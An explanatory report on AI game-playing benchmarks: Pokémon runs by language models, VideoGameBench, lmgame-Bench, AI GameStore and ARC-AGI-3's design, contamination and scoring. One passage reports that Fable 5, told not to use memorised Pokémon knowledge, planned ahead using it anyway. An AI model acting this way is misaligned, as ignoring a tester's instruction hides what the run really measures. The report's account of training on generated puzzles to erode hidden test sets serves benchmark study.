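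The reward may be part of the difficulty. *STRATAGEM* (2026) points out that a reward for winning favours tricks that work in only one game as much as reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. Its method adds a reward for abstract reasoning that does not depend on the game's details. This led to substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code, which were smaller without the extra reward. However, a model trained this way learns partly from a judgement about what good reasoning looks like, not only from the game.

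The following results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different baselines.

| Study | Training games | Test games or tasks | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | 13 Atari games | 7 other Atari games | Much faster learning in 3; slower in *Robotank* |
| Rusu and colleagues | *Pong*, *River Raid*, *Seaquest* | 12 other Atari games | Median of 16% over scratch, with all three training games |
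| Nichol and colleagues | 47 *Sonic* levels | 11 other *Sonic* levels | PPO 110%, Rainbow 8% over scratch |
| *IMPALA* | 57 Atari games | The same 57 games | No test of transfer; lower mean than separate networks |
| Reed and colleagues | Atari and other games, text, images, robotics | Atari *Boxing* | None; scratch seemed better |
| Lee and colleagues | 41 Atari games | 5 other Atari games | All five pretraining methods beat CQL from scratch |
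| *Kinetix* | Random physics tasks | Held-out physics tasks | Generally faster than scratch; slower in one task |
| *NitroGen* | More than 1,000 games | Unseen games | Success rate up to 52% higher than from scratch |
| *Play to Generalize* | *Snake*, *Rotation* | Mathematics and other subjects | Significant gain over the untrained model |
| *lmgame-Bench* | Small *Sokoban* or *Tetris* | Other games, planning, mathematics, database queries | Gains in games and planning; none on GSM8K or BIRD |

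## Pokémon and other commercial games played by language models

Lumine 2 learned to play from recordings of 134 games. A general language model can attempt a commercial game without such training, because it can read a description of the controls and interpret a picture of the screen. In 2025, developers began streaming language models' attempts to finish *Pokémon*. The models needed a lot of help from software at first, but by July 2026 two had finished a *Pokémon* game from screenshots alone. This is good evidence that models have become better at long tasks, but weaker evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar game, because many *Pokémon* walkthroughs are available online.

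### From screenshot to button press

A harness connects the model to the game. The blogger qingze, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), published the code of a very simple one, about 800 lines long. It repeats four steps:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes.
2. The model describes what it sees, decides what to do and replies with a few button presses, such as "up" five times.
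3. The harness presses the buttons in an emulator.
4. When the picture stops changing, the harness takes a new screenshot.

A picture on every turn would soon make the conversation too long for the model to process, so after every 20 turns the model writes a short summary that replaces the earlier messages and pictures. Only the notes are sure to be kept, so a mistake in them can ruin a run. In an early test, a small model wrote in its notes that "All movement directions fail". It relied on this note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run.

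Most harnesses give the model more help. They can read the game's working memory and give the model the character's coordinates, the team's health or which squares the character can walk on. Some include a pathfinding tool that walks the character to a chosen place. Of nine well-known open-source harnesses that qingze studied, only one gave the model only screenshots.

### Claude, Gemini and GPT play Pokémon

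In *Pokémon*, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, wins eight badges and then fights a final series of opponents. *Red* and *Blue* are two versions of the same 1990s game, and *FireRed* is a later remake.

David Hershey of Anthropic started the stream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, that the aim was to see how Claude handles very long tasks. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the harness had three tools for pressing buttons, keeping notes and walking to a point on the screen. It also gave Claude text read from the game's memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym.

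Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a more elaborate harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished *Blue* in May 2025. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes Google's description of the harness. It gave the model data from the game's memory along with the screenshot. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out mistakes. Other copies had instructions for finding paths and for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. The first completion took about 106,500 actions and 816 hours. A second, with a newer version of the model and a more developed harness, took 36,801 actions and 406 hours.

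TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* (2025) reports that GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

Claude took another year to beat the game. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in an office building called Silph Co., where the player needs a key card that is lying on the floor. The model often failed to notice objects on the ground, and when it did notice them, it thought they were worthless. It spent over 50,000 steps there, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers, because it kept writing down the wrong effects for the switches.

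Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches there, and the model seemed unable to see the switches. One viewer reported instead that it sometimes noticed a switch but dismissed it as decoration. Its successor, Opus 4.7, recognised the switches and finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026.

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness. Neither gives the number of steps or hours the model took.

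| Model and game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Game data, notes, navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* (second run) | Game data, reviewer, pathfinding and puzzle helpers | Finished in 36,801 actions, 406 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Walkable squares marked, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | Finished |
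| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Screenshots without maps or navigation aids | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed* | Vision-only harness | Finished |

### Why the runs cannot be ranked

GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Gemini's 36,801 actions may not be comparable, because a single step or action can cover different amounts of play. Crossing a room 20 squares wide takes 20 steps if the model presses one button at a time, four if it can press five per step, and one if a pathfinding tool moves the character. The limit on presses per step can also change between runs with the same model family. A reader of *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* pointed out that Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences of presses than its predecessors. It may have needed more presses than Opus 4.6.

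*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* notes that similar projects gave other models significantly more help than Claude received. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Joel Z was still changing Gemini's harness during its first run, and the comparison between Gemini and Claude is "not a rigorous benchmark".

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by running five models with the same harness. The models played *Pokémon Emerald* until they beat the first gym leader. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, at about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The ranking still depends on the measure, because Gemini 3 Pro was slower than Gemini 3 Flash but used fewer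 actions.

A shared harness does not guarantee a fair test either, since it may suit some models better than others. OpenAI made this complaint about the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. In Karten and colleagues' competition, no leading model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness, so testers could not leave it out.

### VideoGameBench: raw screenshots and secret games

In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) removed most of the help. The same agent has to play ten test games from the 1990s, including *Doom II*, *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*. The model receives the screen, a description of the controls and the aim of the game. It can keep notes, but the rules forbid maps, hints and data from the game's memory. Three of the games are secret, to discourage developers from building agents for particular titles.

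A program measures progress by comparing each frame of the model's game with pictures of important moments from YouTube walkthrough videos. If the furthest match appears 30 minutes into a ten-hour walkthrough, the model has completed 5% of the game.

The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48%. Each reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8%, and scored zero in the other nine games, including *Pokémon Crystal*. In the same month, Gemini finished the very similar *Pokémon Blue* with Joel Z's harness, which is probably the clearest sign of how much a harness can contribute.

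Slow responses were part of the problem, because the games kept running while the model generated its next action. An easier version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the game during this time, but the best score over its three test games was still only 1.6%. The models also made basic mistakes. In *Doom II*, one model used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. In *Zelda: Link's Awakening*, models correctly located the door at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" even when the character was not in line with it. This resembles the gap between knowing and doing that BALROG found in NetHack.

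Results on the secret games provide little evidence about memorisation so far. Every model scored zero on them, but the models also scored zero on almost all the public games, so there was no gap between the two sets that memorisation could explain.

These scores are from early 2025. In July 2026, qingze still cited 0.48% as the best result under comparable conditions, although Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* by then. *FireRed* is not in the benchmark, so finishing it does not produce a score, but Fable 5's success makes 0.48% a poor guide to what current models can do.

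### lmgame-Bench: adding vision and memory separately

*lmgame-Bench* measures how much each part of a harness helps a model play six familiar games. Testers can switch two modules on or off. The perception module turns the screen into text, such as "Box at (2,3)", though for grid games such as *Sokoban* it takes this information directly from the game program. The memory module stores recent moves and adds written lessons about what to avoid. The benchmark's researchers also trained a model on *Sokoban* and *Tetris*.

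Without the modules, 40% of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play. With them, 86.7% of runs beat it. The effect depends on the game:

| Model and game | No modules | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Sokoban* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini, *Sokoban* | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o, *2048* | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, *2048* | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

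Gemini and o4-mini planned moves in *Sokoban* much better once they no longer had to find the boxes in a picture. In *2048*, where the player slides numbered tiles together, the improvement came from a memory module. But random play scores 100.4, so memory mostly brought the weaker models up to the level of chance. The stronger model o3 wrote the module's lessons, so some of the improvement may be due to o3's advice.

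The researchers checked two games for contamination. For *Super Mario Bros.*, they shuffled pictures from the first level and asked the models to put them in order. A few models did moderately well, but they were not consistently the best players, so memory of the level probably did not determine the game scores.

In *Ace Attorney*, however, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, models whose output was closer to transcripts published by fans also tended to score higher. When the researchers hid the names, reworded the text and required the models to explain their reasoning, this link disappeared, and the ranking instead followed the quality of the models' reasoning.

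By June 2025, Lmgame Bench's *Leaderboard* ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first, ahead of o3. Claude scored higher than o3 in *Candy Crush* (558 to 106) but lower in *Ace Attorney* (1.3 to 8). The ranking is hard to trust because the leaderboard seems to use two scales for *2048*, listing 3,844 points for Claude and 128.2 for o3.

### AI GameStore: rebuilding popular games

The AI GameStore is an attempt to keep producing new test games. People far outscored AI models on its games in two minutes of play. Ying and colleagues started with 7,500 games from the Apple App Store's top charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each game could be played in a few minutes, written in JavaScript and scored with a number, and whether it needed much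 specialised knowledge, as poker does. This left 100 games.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and then a person played the game and told the model what to fix. Producing a game took about half an hour on average. People can also propose new rules for the model to add, so one original game can have many variants.

The scoring formula sets the typical human score in each game at 100:

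normalised score = 100 × model's score / median human score, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000

The overall result is the geometric mean, which depends heavily on the weakest games. A model that equalled people in half the games and got the minimum of 1 in the other half would score √(100 × 1), or 10. The best model's 8.5% can therefore combine very different results across games. The models typically reached 10% to 30% of the human level in games where they made progress, and less than 1% in another 30% to 40% of the games.

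The models had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. They scored similarly in puzzles and other games that need little speed, so slow reactions were probably not the main reason. These first results cover models released in 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so they may understate what newer models can do.

### How much do walkthroughs help?

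According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Claude and Gemini routinely mention facts they have memorised about *Pokémon*. Gemini's first run got further than an early Claude run because Gemini remembered that the way out of Cerulean City is behind a tree the player can cut down.

Memory of later games can also mislead a model. In those games, the centres that heal the player's creatures have red roofs and the shops have blue ones. All the roofs in Cerulean City are blue, and every model at first mistook the healing centre for a shop.

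The blogger qingze found more direct evidence of memorisation by giving Fable 5 a Chinese translation of *FireRed* and the simple harness. The model won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The instructions had told it not to rely on memorised knowledge of *Pokémon*, but its notes included a plan to collect "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game introduced that item. It also wrote town names in English when the screen showed them in Chinese.

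With the same harness, Fable 5 did much worse in a Chinese version of *Crystal*. It spent 763 turns, including several restarts, without getting past an early stretch of road. Its notes contained the general aims of the game but few details of the kind it had known about *FireRed*.

In *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), qingze then tested the model on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game whose Spanish original came out in January 2026. The game is based on *FireRed* but has a new story, and the model had probably seen little or nothing about it in training. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

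| | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Mentions of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

In the fan-made game, the model walked past a healing centre and noted that the building looked like one. Hours later, a character sent the model to that centre, but it could not work out where to go.

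The comparison suggests that memorised guides help a great deal, but it cannot measure how much, because there was only one run of each game and the fan-made game starts in a difficult maze. The planned follow-up uses a version of *FireRed* with a rearranged map, which would make the difficulty easier to match.

Karten and colleagues argue that turning knowledge of *Pokémon* into thousands of good decisions is a different ability from recalling facts. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. even though any good guide explains where to find the key card, which supports their argument. A completed run is therefore evidence of skill at navigation, memory and planning, but it does not show how well the model would do without knowing roughly where to go next.

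### Secret, altered and new games

VideoGameBench keeps the titles of three games secret, which stops developers from designing a harness around them but does not remove guides from the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides exist for virtually all video games, and a model may recognise a famous game from its first screen.

Altering a game makes some of that knowledge useless. The new wording in *Ace Attorney* made knowledge of the original script useless, and a rearranged map would do the same to knowledge of directions, but the model still knows the genre, the menus and the usual rules. If its score falls, the tester has to show that the altered game is no harder than the original, for example by having people play both.

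New games have no existing walkthroughs. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, so guides to the first one may have helped. The AI GameStore has a similar weakness. When Ying and colleagues asked people to compare the rebuilt games with the originals, the rules scored 85.6 out of 100 for similarity, so a model that has read about the original may know a good strategy for the copy. The variants with new rules should be better tests, but only while they stay private, because people write guides to any game that becomes popular.

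Testers can also give every model the rules and measure how much it improves with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* (2026) does this with a commercial card game. Each model gets the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and plays 10 or 30 times while keeping notes. An expert human scores 20 out of 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored far below that and did not improve over 30 games.

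## ARC-AGI-3: how the games are built, kept secret and scored

Published guides are less of a problem for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize made 135 new games for it and kept 110 of them secret. The results are easy to misread because the score counts every move. An agent that finishes every level of every game but needs three times as many moves as people do scores only 11%.

### What a player sees

Each game is a grid of up to 64 by 64 squares in 16 possible colours. There are seven kinds of action: five keys, a click on any square, and an undo. Most games use only some of these. The player can see which actions are available but not what they do. If clicking is available, the player can choose from 4,096 squares, with no sign of which ones respond. The game waits for each move, and only moves count towards the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

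At launch, ARC Prize gave language models a prompt that began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explained how to reply. A player has to work out what winning means, and the only sign of success is that the next level appears. A player who loses has to restart the level. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that the restart counts as a move and that the earlier moves stay on the count. An agent also cannot return to a completed level to improve its result, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026).

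In the public game ls20, four keys move an object around a map. A bar on the screen shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe what the player has to discover in the first three levels:

1. An exit opens only for a symbol of the right shape, and another object on the map changes the symbol's shape.
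2. Pellets refill the step counter.
3. The symbol now has a colour as well as a shape.

The researchers chose names like "exit" and "pellet", but the player sees only coloured shapes and must use moves to find out what each one does. A player who understood level 1 has only the pellets to figure out in level 2. In the preview version, the last level also hid part of the map.

In other games, the player has nothing to steer. In ft09, the player clicks on tiles to complete a pattern. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must not. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach the right heights.

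### Rules for the designers

ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games by hand. Its designers could rely only on core knowledge, which here includes intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing. They could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Even the games' informal names are secret, because a name might reveal the goal.

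These rules remove a lot of cultural knowledge but not all of it. For example, ls20 has a step counter, refills and limited lives. These are video game conventions, and people who have played many games will probably recognise them sooner than people who haven't.

Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics, and the first level is an easy introduction. Later levels are supposed to be harder because they combine earlier lessons, not because they are bigger or more obscure. People should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes.

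The designers also had to avoid repeating themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of novelty, in which two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions put together:

length(joint solution) ≤ ½ × [length(solution A) + length(solution B)]

Two games with separate solutions of 300 and 200 lines would fail the test if a 250-line program solved both. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the 300-line solution must have been longer than necessary if 250 lines can solve both games. If programmers always found the shortest solutions, only pairs of games with practically the same solution would fail.

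To limit luck, another rule says that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check this, a program maps the level as a network of states connected by actions. The chance of winning from any state is the average of the chances from the states its actions lead to. When a level has too many states to map fully, the program can still put bounds on that chance.

Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize accepts some lucky wins on introductory levels, but later levels had to remain unbeaten through a million random moves.

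### How the earlier ARC puzzles became contaminated

ARC Prize also kept test puzzles secret in the earlier versions of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the public ones should not have helped much with the private ones.

Reasoning models weakened this protection, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could get around it. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to overlap with the private ones even if none of those have leaked.

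Competitors have openly used generated puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 competition used them heavily and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91%.

The best clue that commercial models have trained on ARC data is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. Its reasoning contained the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and the label magenta for 6, both of which are correct.

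*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data is well represented in the model. That seems right, but much ARC material is public, so the evidence does not show that Google trained on private puzzles or generated new ones to raise the score. ARC Prize believes that leading models have been trained on enough similar material to weaken both benchmarks, but leaves open whether this was deliberate.

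### Public and private games

If training on similar puzzles is the problem, secrecy is not enough. The secret games also have to differ from the public ones.

| Set | Games | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | To demonstrate the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | To test companies' models over the internet |
| Fully private | 55 | To score the ARC Prize competition |

ARC-AGI-3 gives developers far less to train on than ARC-AGI-2 does. It has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The public games are also easier, and ARC Prize chose them partly because they are fun. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, have little overlap with the public ones, and require players to combine more ideas.

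The semi-private set could leak, because a company's servers receive the games while its model plays them. Only a few partners have the fully private set.

High scores on the public games are weak evidence of ability because the games contain no randomness. A list of moves that wins once will win every time, as in the early Atari tests. ARC Prize demonstrated this by publishing a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human games. ARC Prize does not report public scores on its official leaderboard.

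A developer could still prepare for the format. ARC Prize has released the software behind the games, along with instructions for making new ones, so a company could have a model write thousands of games and then train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this and says the official leaderboard will focus on systems that have not been specially prepared, but ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data to check. The main protection is therefore that the hidden games have different mechanics.

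### How people did

ARC Prize tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The staff did not mention AI or ARC Prize. Participants got the same short prompt as the models and could see which actions were available.

Each person had one attempt at a game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a firm limit of 30. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The paper reports 414 candidate games and 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data, reports 458 participants.

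About ten people tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them, playing separately, completed every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck.

This is what ARC Prize means when it calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans. It does not mean that everyone can solve every game, as the results for some of the public games show:

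| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| vc33 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| g50t | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

People finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. In 15 of these games, fewer than half the players reached the end.

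The requirement of two successes is lenient. A game that only one person in five could finish would still pass about 62% of the time with ten testers. But many people who failed had learned a good deal. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels. In cd82, two of the 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished the game.

### What the 2025 preview taught ARC Prize

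Completing levels is not always a sign of understanding, as ARC Prize learned from a contest it ran in July and August 2025. Entrants could practise on ls20, ft09 and vc33, and ARC Prize then tested eight of the 12 submissions on three hidden games. It ranked them by the number of levels completed, but also calculated an early version of the efficiency score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results:

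| Entry | Method | Levels | Moves | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps game states and learns which are promising | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps game states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model that often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

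The top three all relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. StochasticGoose, for example, made nearly 350 fruitless clicks in vc33 before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

The third-placed entry, by Rudakov, used no training. It divides the picture into areas of a single colour and ranks them by how likely they are to be buttons or other useful objects. It records every screen it reaches and every action it has tried there. If the current screen has an untried action of high enough priority, it takes one. Otherwise, it follows the shortest known route to a screen that has one. It tries lower-priority actions only when the higher-priority ones run out.

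In Rudakov and colleagues' own tests, this method typically solved 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games when given eight hours. A bug had lowered its score in the contest. The method failed from the third level of ls20 onwards because it had too many possible states to search. With a limit of 4,000 moves per game, a system built on GPT-4.1 completed five levels of the hidden games and random play completed six.

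Ranking entries by levels completed would therefore have favored those that kept trying for many moves. Under the efficiency score, Tomas Engine earned slightly more for completing one level in 79 moves than Rudakov's entry did for completing 12. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to beat by brute force and that efficiency was a better signal of intelligence. Players' feedback also led it to add the undo button and show which actions are available.

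The early score penalized slow agents less than the current one does. On March 9, 2026, ARC Prize began squaring each level's efficiency and giving later levels more weight, according to the changelog of its *ARC-AGI Toolkit*. The full benchmark came out 16 days later.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and ARC Prize pronounces it "ray". For each completed level, it compares the number of moves the agent made, a, with a human baseline, h:

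level score S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent scores zero for a level it does not complete. For a completed level, it scores 100% if it matches the baseline, 25% if it takes twice as many moves, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. The limit of 1.15 stops one shortcut from dominating the result.

The game score is a weighted average, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k:

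game score = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

A cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never completed. The total score is the average of the agent's scores on all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, fewer than any real one, and the baseline is ten moves for each. An agent completes four levels and fails the last:

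| Level | Weight | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores 4.06 / 15, or about 27%. The cap is 10 / 15, or 67%, so it doesn't affect this score. If the agent had beaten the baseline easily on the first four levels, its weighted average would have been 77% and the cap would have reduced it to 67%.

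The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The official documentation supports the text, since it squares the ratio first and then limits the level score to 115%. Using the printed formula would raise the example from 27% to 28%.

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. When an even number of people completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their two counts. The pay may also have made the baselines more lenient, because people earned a bonus for finishing games and nothing for using fewer moves.

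To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent on any level where it has used five times the human number of moves. The agent then can't play the later levels, which carry more weight. The paper argues that the cutoff hardly affects the result, because a level completed more slowly than that would score less than 4% anyway, but this counts only the loss on the level itself. In the example, an agent that needed 60 moves to understand the first level but could match people on the other four would score 0 instead of about 94%.

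### Criticism and the April 2026 revision

On March 25, 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things, since the 100% means that people had solved every game, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out this difference at the time.

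The original baseline was also stricter than the current one. It was the second-best performance among about ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. Critics objected that this compared AI with unusually efficient people. Someone who finished every level but took 1.5 times as many moves as the second-best player would have scored 44%.

ARC Prize replied that the testers were ordinary members of the public with no special training. On April 14, however, it changed the baseline from the second-best player's move count to the median and raised the limit on each level's score to 115% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 moves, the old baseline is 12 and the new one is 15. An agent that takes 15 moves scores 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

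ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest moves, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. The old limit also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. ARC Prize found that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI. It updated 15 public games on the same day, so public scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

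The revision did not settle the argument about squaring and weighting. The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, argues that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason and that the weights make this worse by favouring the hardest levels. As a result, the score barely distinguishes between systems that are far from human level. For example, an agent that takes 10 times as many moves as people scores 1%, and one that takes 20 times as many scores 0.25%.

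ARC Prize defends its scoring formula by arguing that a simple ratio would be too generous, since an agent that needed twice as many moves as people would get half marks. It adapted the formula from a standard robotics measure that rewards both reaching a destination and taking a short route. Later levels count for more because an agent can sometimes pass the early ones by chance.

These are good reasons to penalise brute force, but the score is still hard to interpret. In a five-level game, an agent that completes every level using three times as many moves as people scores 11%, while one that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. It is debatable which has learned more, and readers need to know how many levels each completed to tell them apart.

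It is also unclear what an ordinary person would score. momom2 estimated 40% to 80%, using the published graphs and help from Claude. The data on the public games supports a figure well below 100%. Of the ten people who tried ft09, four completed all six levels, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Because of the cap on unfinished games, their average score could not have exceeded 46%, however few moves they used. For the five public games that exactly ten people tried, the same calculation gives an average of at most 67%. Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for the hidden games, because ARC Prize has released players' records only for the public ones.

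## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026: from under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on its hidden games. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but some came from changes to the harness, which controls how much of its earlier thinking a model can look back on. An earlier version of Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

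ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also uses each company's own features for preserving private reasoning and summarising long conversations. The table gives scores on the 55 semi-private games. The March scores come from *ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each model's best score. Faisal reports the Standard scores for October and November.

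| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
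| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 0.26% score in ARC Prize's launch announcement predates the April scoring change. There was only one official harness until the summer, so the table lists earlier scores under Standard.

### Why the models of spring 2026 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models on the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

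The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its fourth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth, the key that applied the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data, such as *Tetris*, *Sokoban* and CoinRun. In ls20, the player alters a symbol to match an exit, but GPT-5.5 thought the game was *Breakout* and wasted moves testing that idea. ARC Prize had kept cultural knowledge out of the games so that it would give no advantage, but here such knowledge hurt the models' play, much as the princess misled the human players in Dubey and colleagues' game.

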